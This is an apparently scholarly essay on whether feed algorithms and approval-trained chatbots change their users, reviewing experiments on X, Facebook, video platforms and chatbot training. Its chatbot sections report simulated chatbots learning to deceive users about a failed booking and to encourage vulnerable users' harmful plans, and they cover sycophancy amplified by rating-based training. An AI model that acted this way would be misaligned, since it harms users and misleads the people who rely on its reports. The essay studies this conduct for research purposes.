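Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, lists explanations from the researchers themselves. Three months may have been too short, and people may be especially hard to persuade during a bitter election. People with the chronological feed also still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* adds that Meta was then using emergency measures to show people higher-quality news, so the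 algorithm may have been milder than usual.

The algorithm may also have had its effect before the experiment began. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They paid active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, and 4,965 completed the study. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the team could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

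Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to being more conservative than about 55% of it. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or affective polarization.

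The difference may come from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, which supplied 11% of its posts but 27% of those in the chronological feed. Among people who switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Turning the algorithm off doesn't undo these choices, which would have put 60% more posts by conservative accounts in even a chronological feed. This would also explain why people who left Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarised, since leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm.

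However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that its effects last by comparing two groups of people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may differ in ways that matter. For example, they were somewhat older and more educated. The team found that the measured differences don't explain the result, but acknowledges that unmeasured ones, such as a desire for control, might.

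In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 US users of X a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as opposition to any cooperation between parties, and flagged posts with at least four. It flagged about a tenth of the posts in a typical feed. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down some users' feeds and added about 11 a day to other users' feeds.

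Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these differences to about three years of change in US polarization. But both effects only just reached statistical significance, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so we don't know whether they lasted. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while using the feed, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

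X's own algorithm favours hostile posts too. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that the algorithm chose for each of 806 users with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The political tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.24 standard deviations more animosity towards the other side and left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side. Readers were reacting to individual tweets, and Milli and colleagues warn that the reactions may not persist. A feed might irritate people every day without changing their overall opinion of the other party.

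Many people have worried more about video, especially that YouTube leads viewers to extreme content. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, people watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four recommendations. Some people got two recommendations that shared the political slant of the last video and two that opposed it, while others got three that shared it and one that opposed it.

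The slanted recommendations affected what people watched. They raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. But they barely changed people's attitudes. The only significant shifts were in one experiment, where two groups became more conservative by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The design could detect persuasion, because people with moderate views did respond to whether their first video was liberal or conservative. In the fourth experiment, the team showed people sequences of increasingly extreme videos and again found little effect. The experiments involved 8,883 people, but an average session in the first three lasted only 23 minutes, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

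These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes. Length of exposure matters but can't fully explain the differences, since a week of reordering changed feelings and three months without Meta's algorithm did not. The extension removed about 91% of the most hostile posts and left most of the feed alone. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it reduced incivility but increased political content. Opinions about a current event also seem easier to change than party loyalty, and behaviour is easier to change than either. The experiments are strong evidence that feeds change what people watch, whom they follow and how long they stay. The evidence that feeds change political attitudes is weaker, and the effects are small.

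### Are the changed people easier to serve?

Russell's argument about recommenders holds only if they change people's opinions and the new opinions make people more active or more predictable. Several of the experiments measured both people's attitudes and their use of the platform.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Attitudes | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (Guess and colleagues) | Algorithm off | No significant change | About 21% less time |
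| X (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithm on | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| X (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithm off | No significant change | No significant change |
| X (Piccardi and colleagues) | Fewer hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party | No significant change |
| X (Piccardi and colleagues) | More hostile posts | 2.48 degrees colder | No significant change |
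| YouTube-like site (Liu and colleagues) | Slanted recommendations | Little or no change | 7.3 minutes longer in one group, 4.9 minutes shorter in another |

Attitudes and engagement changed together only when X users switched the algorithm on, and even then the change in views may have been unrelated to the rise in engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, and more of them were entertainment. Such posts could keep people on X whether or not their opinions changed.

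The reordering experiment is a more direct test because it changed people's hostility and then measured their activity. It found no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how often they liked posts. Hostile political posts also attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones. This is some evidence against the idea that hostile users are more profitable, but the experiment was too small to settle the question. For example, people who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but it would matter to a platform if it were real.

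More engagement doesn't mean people are getting what they want. Twitter's internal tests had shown that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues asked users to rate tweets by whether they wanted to see others like them. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political choices less (by 0.18). When the researchers reranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

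The most useful evidence on this second question comes from an attempt to make people use a platform less. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers to go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 users in a randomly chosen treatment group with 100,000 in a control group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked the clips higher for each user in the treatment group until that user had received one. About 18% of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2% of the control group.

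The campaign backfired. During the week it ran, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher. If the whole effect came from people who received a clip because of the campaign, their night-time use nearly doubled during the campaign week. A single clip of less than 30 seconds seems unlikely to cause that by itself.

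Luo and colleagues argue that the clips gave the recommender new data about what people like. If it underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it shows them few celebrity videos and so collects little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign broke this cycle by making the recommender show a clip it would otherwise have left out. Some people watched, and the recommender began to show them more entertainment of related kinds. On this account, people's tastes stayed the same, and the recommender's estimates of those tastes improved.

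To check this, the researchers split what people watched into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × conversion rate.

The conversion rate is the share of recommended videos that people play. Suppose a feed contains ten celebrity videos and someone plays three of them. If the recommender later shows 20 and the person plays six, the conversion rate is still 30%, so the person's interest in celebrities may not have changed even though the recommender has. If it still shows ten and the person plays six, the rate has doubled to 60%. The person may have become more interested in celebrities, or the recommender may have chosen better celebrity videos.

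The recommender gave a larger share of recommendations to categories that celebrity fans had tended to see before the experiment, such as games and anime. A category's share tended to grow more if it was more closely linked to celebrity content (p < 0.001). Conversion rates rose in almost every category, but the size of the rise was not clearly related to the strength of that link (p = 0.23). This pattern fits better with a recommender that had learned to choose better videos of every kind than with clips that worked like advertisements for celebrity culture, which we would expect to increase interest in related videos in particular.

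It would also fit people who had become more willing to watch anything, which Luo and colleagues cannot fully exclude. They point out that the campaign did not increase viewing of live streams, which a different system handles. But a weak relation between conversion rates and celebrity content does not prove that there was no relation. Their account also predicts the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Staying up late for several weeks could also become a habit, which would change the person even if their taste in videos stayed the same.

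Better knowledge of users is still the most plausible explanation for much of the effect. The experiment therefore shows that a recommender can gain a lot after a small change to its feed without necessarily changing anyone's preferences. It also shows that better knowledge can have effects people might not welcome, since it helped the recommender entertain the same users the campaign was meant to encourage to go to bed.

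A clearer test would use a prediction model that stops learning before the experiment starts. Researchers would later show both groups the same randomly chosen videos and compare how well the model predicted what they watched. The model would have learned nothing new about either group, so if it did better on the treated one, those people would have become more predictable. Both groups would need to see the same videos because a feed full of popular ones might make anyone's choices easier to guess.

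### Did the recommender learn to change people because it paid?

These experiments can't show whether a recommender learned to change people, because none of them varied how much training rewarded it for doing so. They switched feeds on and off, reordered posts or promoted particular videos, but left the recommender's training goal alone. Even if a feed had made its users more predictable, this could be a by-product. The recommender in the sleep campaign did learn from people's responses, but it did not select the clips as a way of changing anyone, because the company had chosen to promote them.

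The effects could plausibly be a by-product, given what is known about X's algorithm. Milli and colleagues report that in April 2023 it ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking by such predictions is largely myopic. But Milli and colleagues note that platforms compare versions of their algorithms and keep those that retain more users. This resembles the selection that increased drift in Krueger and colleagues' toy news service.

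The conservative shift on X also doesn't show that conservative users were more profitable. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the effects of a platform's algorithm may depend on its owner's preferences. They also cite an earlier study that found the algorithm favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Neither point establishes why the algorithm favoured this content.

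A better experiment would randomly divide users into four groups and train a separate recommender for three of them, all from the same starting point. The first recommender would learn only from immediate responses, and the second would learn to maximise engagement over many months. The third would have the same long-term goal as the second, but its reward would be calculated as if its users' preferences had not changed, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed. The fourth group would get a chronological or random feed throughout the experiment, to show how people's tastes drift without a trained recommender.

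If the second recommender changed people more than the first, the cause would be that it looks further ahead. But the extra change could still be a by-product, so the comparison with the third recommender is more important. The second and third would look equally far ahead, but only the second could gain by changing what people want. If the second also changed people more than the third did, and its users were easier for the frozen model to predict, that would be good evidence that it had learned to change people because it gained from doing so.

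Researchers would have to keep the groups separate. In the sleep experiment, both groups shared one underlying recommender, so what it learned from the treatment group could have affected the control group too. Luo and colleagues expect this to have made their estimates too low. Sharing a model would be a bigger problem in a comparison of training methods, because it would blur the difference that researchers wanted to measure. Friends and popular creators could also carry effects from one group to another, so it might be better to assign whole regions to each group instead of individual users. The company would also have to stop choosing between versions of the myopic recommender according to how many users they retained, because that would reintroduce the long-term incentive.

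Such an experiment would need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

15.7 / d² people.

Detecting a difference of 0.12, the size of the shift in political views on X, would take about 1,100 people per group. But two recommenders would probably differ by less than an algorithm differs from no algorithm. If the difference were 0.03, each group would need more than 17,000 people, and assigning whole regions would raise the number further. That is a small number of people for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but a large one for a team that has to recruit and pay participants. The experiment should also last much longer than seven weeks, since the aim is to find out what a recommender learns to do over months.

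The experiment would also raise ethical problems, because one group would get a recommender that might learn to manipulate them. Participants would need to know this and agree to it. Researchers would need to monitor participants' preferences and stop the experiment if those preferences began to change in harmful ways.

The biggest obstacle is access. Gauthier and colleagues could work without X's cooperation because X let users choose their own feed, but no platform lets users change how its recommender is trained. Platformer reports that Michael Wagner, the independent rapporteur for the 2020 Meta studies, concluded that researchers who depend on a company's permission are not really independent. He said outsiders often don't know enough about a platform's systems to know what to ask for. Researchers could avoid asking by training their own recommenders to reorder feeds through a browser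 extension. Piccardi and colleagues used an extension this way, but with fixed rules. A recommender that has to learn what effects its choices have months later would need far more data than about a thousand volunteers produce in a week.

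## Do chatbots trained on approval change their users?

Meta has varied a chatbot's training goal in an experiment on real users. None of the experiments on social media feeds did this with the recommender. Other companies have described what happened when they trained chatbots on people's approval.

### How approval becomes a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's judgements. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, paid raters compare two replies to the same message. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to score replies so that

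P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

Further training then makes high-scoring replies more common. Some companies also use ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up or down. These ratings are free, and the chatbot has some information about the people who give them, which it usually lacks for paid raters.

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm what users believe even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias among raters can increase it. In an idealised version of the training, the chance of each reply becomes

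new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. The agreeing reply then scores about 0.41 higher. If the model agreed 30% of the time before training, it will agree 49% of the time when β is 2. When β is 4 it will agree 68% of the time, which is more than the share of raters who wanted agreement. But a model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 2% when β is 2, because training amplifies a habit the model already has.

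In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, such gaps in the score were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They propose lowering the scores of agreeing replies just enough that training doesn't make agreement more common.

A chatbot trained on approval can earn a good rating by giving a better answer or by having a user who is easier to please. Flattery counts here as reshaping users only if it changes what they believe, want or do in a way that affects how hard they are to satisfy later. A waiter who praises every customer's choice of wine may get bigger tips without changing anyone's taste. Ratings tend to arrive soon after a reply, so this training is fairly myopic. It can reward a change in the user that happens within a conversation, but not one that brings better ratings months later.

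### What a model learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to influence the users who rate it. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

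In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, violence or theft. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to give it. Williams and colleagues then made only some users open to influence, with descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The others could make their own decisions and rewarded sensible advice. Even when just 2% of users were open to influence, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

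This contrast is good evidence that the ratings produced the behaviour, since the chatbot didn't encourage users who would have rated it poorly for doing so. The independent users play the same role as the centrists in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. But the chatbot mostly exploited desires its users already had, so this setting provides little evidence about whether it would learn to change those desires.

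Two other settings come closer. In one, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. In the other, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Asking this is a small case of learned reshaping, because a user who no longer wants the trip is easier to satisfy. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the risky-choice setting is unrealistic.

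The attempted remedies did not work well. Mixing in data from ordinary safety training barely reduced the therapist chatbot's harmful advice, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safer. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried more often to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not reveal the problem. When only 2% of users were open to influence, the trained chatbot scored about the same on them as the original.

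Williams and colleagues also asked the trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often proposed manipulating people for their own benefit. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply, so this may not be planning, although it looks like it. The training conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful.

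The main limitation is that all the users were simulated, and their weaknesses were part of the design. The results carried over to larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. Later work has used ratings from real people, and its results are less extreme.

### Training on real people's reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained three chatbots that differed only in how much the prediction counted. In each chatbot's reward, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the prediction had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

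Meta then assigned users to the three chatbots at random, with at least a million messages for each. Compared with the first chatbot, the second received 9.7% more hearts and the third 28% more. At the usual rate of about 10 hearts per 10,000 messages, a 28% increase would add about 3. The chatbots' tone became "more positive and bubbly", but their scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the team pushed the training too far, the chatbot began to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to end a conversation.

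This is the strongest evidence that training on real users' approval selects for behaviour that wins approval, because nothing else about the training differed. It does not show that the users changed, since the same people with the same tastes could have given more hearts because the replies were warmer.

The experiment also shows how a longer-term incentive could arise. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Han and colleagues suggest using the predicted number of hearts to help decide which versions to release. A company that did this would select versions for something linked to retention, even if each version had learned only from immediate reactions. Krueger and colleagues found that similar selection could reveal incentives that ordinary training had hidden.

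In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the causes. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory, and a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The new version did well on routine tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial release, the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off,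 but the company released it because of the users' response.

User approval therefore affected the update twice, as a reward in training and in the decision to release it. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed too many things at once to show how much the new reward mattered. It also published no evidence that the update had changed any users, so the episode is weaker evidence than Meta's experiment, in which only one weight varied.

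OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might help, since people may later regret advice they liked at the time. But training a chatbot on satisfaction over many months could also reward it for making users dependent on it, which training on short-term feedback would not do. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how the company measures satisfaction.

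Training on preferences doesn't always favour harmful influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, for example by ruling on a moral question that the user should settle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. The researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups to imitate stronger training. The share of replies that took over the user's judgement hardly changed.

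The preference model thus neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour. The conversations were artificial and the program that classified the replies made mistakes, which could have hidden a small effect. Still, the result suggests that what a chatbot learns from approval depends on whose approval counts and what other qualities the reward includes.

### Do the users change?

The clearest evidence of an effect on users comes from experiments in which researchers, rather than training, determined how the chatbot behaved. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first found that 11 leading models approved of people's actions 49% more often than humans did, on average. In 2,000 disputes from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

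The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half had a chatbot that took their side about as often as commercial models do, and half had one that disapproved of what they had done. People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those with the critical chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one.

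People still preferred the flattering chatbot. They rated its replies about 9% higher in the live conversations, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Whether its tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how they judged the conflict. Telling people the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not protect them from its influence.

These experiments show that flattery can change people's judgement after a single conversation. But Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The team also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the effects may fade. And they did not test whether flattered people become easier to please. Participants may have wanted to return to a chatbot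 that agreed with them because they already liked agreement.

Dependence takes longer to develop, and the best-known trial of it is harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less.

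However, the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, and lonely people may have talked to it more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the team's two preregistered questions, which compare the voices and the topics, not heavy and light use. Those comparisons gave small and mixed results. For the same amount of daily use, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of dependence than people who used text. But they also averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so holding time constant may hide part of the voice's effect. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT makes people more dependent or lonely than they would have been without it.

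The two trials also measured different things, so they don't conflict. One shows a fairly large effect on how people see a particular quarrel, and the other leaves open whether ordinary use has any effect on their social lives. Sharma and colleagues cite two more randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found a lasting benefit to well-being.

Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not their own, or acting against their own values. The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than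 in those about software (under 1%).

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that did not reflect their values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. But users often already held the false belief and asked Claude to confirm it, and nobody knows what they would have believed without Claude.

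Users' ratings were a poor guide to these harms. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users can give a low rating only for harm they have noticed. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them already regretted it. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was new models, different users or a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot.

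Meta's experiment showed that training selected for approval, but it did not measure how users changed. Cheng's team found changes in users without varying the training. A chatbot version of the four-group experiment proposed for recommenders could vary the training and measure how users change. Months later, all participants would rate the same set of replies. If one group rated the poor replies higher than the others did, that would show that its chatbot had made people easier to please.

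### When users defend the model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Many users objected, and the company temporarily restored the old model for paying customers. In early 2026 it announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4o in February, and protests spread under the hashtag #keep4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which recounts these events, quotes users who called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless".

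*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts by protesters, or 27%. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 6,262 posts, or 10.9% of a larger collection, as being about collective action to keep the model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and missed a model that had felt like a friend.

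Some users had practical reasons to object besides attachment. They had spent months learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and losing it without notice disrupted their businesses. The posts come from people who chose to protest, so they can't show how common attachment was among users or how much of it the model's training caused.

Still, suppose that GPT-4o's warmth made some people attached to it, and that their protests kept it in service longer. Even if nobody intended this, it would count as reshaping if the task includes serving users in the future, because a withdrawn model can't serve anyone. The effect looks like a by-product, as soil is for the Negev snails, since there is no evidence that training rewarded GPT-4o for staying in service.

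User loyalty could shape later models if companies kept the models that users defended, or trained new ones to resemble them. Warmth that inspires loyalty would then become more common partly because it had kept earlier models from being retired, even if no model predicted this and no developer wanted it. One temporary reprieve is not enough to show that this is happening, and OpenAI eventually retired the model anyway.

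## How do institutions come to fit an algorithm?

Suppose a newspaper gets most of its readers from a social media feed, and the feed starts ranking articles higher if they attract comments. An editor tries a few argumentative headlines, and they bring in readers. The newspaper then hires people who are good at writing them, judges reporters by how many comments they get, and signs advertising contracts that assume the extra readers will stay. Rivals copy it, and trainees learn the style as part of the job. If the feed later stopped ranking articles this way, the newspaper would still have the same staff, targets and contracts.

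Practices often persist because other things come to depend on them. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) gives the example of Minitel, a French forerunner of the internet that may have delayed the internet's spread in France. Schools, journals and courts also preserve practices by teaching or enforcing them. An organisation's response to an algorithm can therefore outlast the algorithm by becoming a habit, a contract or a law.

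### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) draws on internal documents to describe the points system the company used, in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. Before adjustments for how well the people involved knew each other, a recipe with 300 likes would score 300, while a post that provoked 20 angry reactions and 20 significant comments would score 700.

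That autumn, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading furthest. He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, which the team attributed to the change. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid these, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had shifted their policies to do better on Facebook.

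These people had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party may prefer not to take responsibility for its own attacks. A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) describes an outside check by Dominik Batorski, whose company analyses social media. He found that negative posts by Polish parties were more likely to get many shares after 2018, so the reward for negative posts does seem to have grown. But of the two largest parties, Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and Law and Justice became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, while much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere, and Facebook never named the party that reported the shift to 80%.

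Negativity doesn't increase engagement for everyone, either. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that across six countries, negative news posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other news posts. However, these averages may combine posts as different as an earthquake report and an attack on a rival party, and they can hide a few divisive posts that get very high engagement.

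The evidence on news publishers is also mixed. Hagey and Horwitz report that traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed and by 46% at Breitbart, a right-wing news site, in the first half of 2018. Digiday's *Viral publishers see sharp engagement drops on Facebook* reports that LittleThings, a publisher of viral stories, closed after Facebook's January 2018 ranking change cut its unpaid reach by 75%. But Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits from Twitter, which had not changed its ranking. They found no measurable fall after the change, though their data ended in March 2018 and would miss slower effects.

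Chiou and Tucker did find a fall of about 14%, though only weakly significant, after a less famous change in December 2017, when Facebook demoted posts that begged for likes and comments. Newer sites lost the most, and some evidence suggested that sites skilled at ranking highly in search engines recovered faster. Reuters Institute interviews at 12 European news organisations suggest that effort also helped after the January change. Organisations that became more active on Facebook generally lost fewer interactions, and some gained.

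The broadest evidence comes from Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*. They asked 1,115 American users which public pages and groups they followed, then classified posts from about 17,000 of those pages and groups. In the year after the January change, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher than expected from earlier trends, equivalent to a rise from 20% to about 23%. The share rose because there were fewer posts about other things, while the number of political posts barely changed.

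Zaman and colleagues interpret this as a change in what Facebook showed people, but their data record what pages posted. The result therefore suggests that pages about hobbies or entertainment posted less or stopped posting, not that political pages posted more. Other events in 2018 could also have contributed.

The testimony is good evidence that people in these organisations believed the reward had changed, but weaker evidence that their output changed as a result. A better test would compare what the same parties posted on Facebook and on a platform that had not changed its ranking, before and after January 2018.

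### What outlasts the reward?

Facebook gradually reduced the points for an angry reaction from five to zero by October 2020. A year later, the Confederation, a far-right party with more Facebook followers than any other in Poland, had not noticed much difference. Zaman and colleagues found that the political share of what pages posted did not fall significantly when Facebook demoted political and civic posts in 2021. This could be because habits outlast their reward, or because Facebook's changes were too small to matter.

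Some publishers adapted to Facebook through contracts. In 2019, after years of complaints from publishers, Facebook launched a separate news tab. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, its parent company Meta reportedly paid about 200 news outlets a total of $90 million a year, then began moving resources away from the tab about three years later. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news also became less visible on the platform, so publishers that had adapted to the 2018 rules faced new ones.

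Laws may last longer. Chiou and Tucker describe an Australian plan to make platforms give news businesses 28 days' notice of any algorithm change likely to significantly affect their traffic. The rule would protect publishers from sudden losses, but it would favour those with staff who could use the notice to adapt.

The Confederation formed in late 2018, so it started under ranking rules it had no part in creating, much as young beavers inherit a pond. Its social media chief gave Facebook about 70% of the credit for the party's entry into parliament. But the comparison with ecological inheritance fails in several ways. Facebook's staff could change the ranking for everyone at once, while a pond lasts until its dam decays. Contracts and laws last only while people uphold them, and people can replace them on purpose. Jansson notes that when Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right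 in 1967, most of its cars already had their steering wheels on the left, which had made overtaking dangerous. Organisations can also copy a successful rival within weeks, without waiting for a new generation. The comparison works best when organisations that don't fit disappear, as LittleThings did.

### How far can a platform move people?

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a company can change what its participants do. They define *performative power* as

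P = max over f of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is what participant u does now, and z_f(u) is what u would do if the company took action f, such as changing its ranking. The function dist measures how much the two differ, E averages over chance, and the sum runs over all N participants. Suppose a video site has four creators and can make only two changes. One would lead the creators to lengthen their videos by 0, 2, 4 and 6 minutes, an average of 3. The other would lead each of them to add 1 minute. The site's performative power over video length is the larger average, 3 minutes.

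Performative power measures what a company could do, so a high value doesn't show that the company has moved anyone or done harm. A low value is more informative, because it means the company has little to gain from making people more predictable. Hardt and colleagues prove that the error of a model trained on existing data is at most 4LP higher than the lowest error the company could achieve by steering people, where P is the company's performative power and L is how sharply the error can change when the data change.

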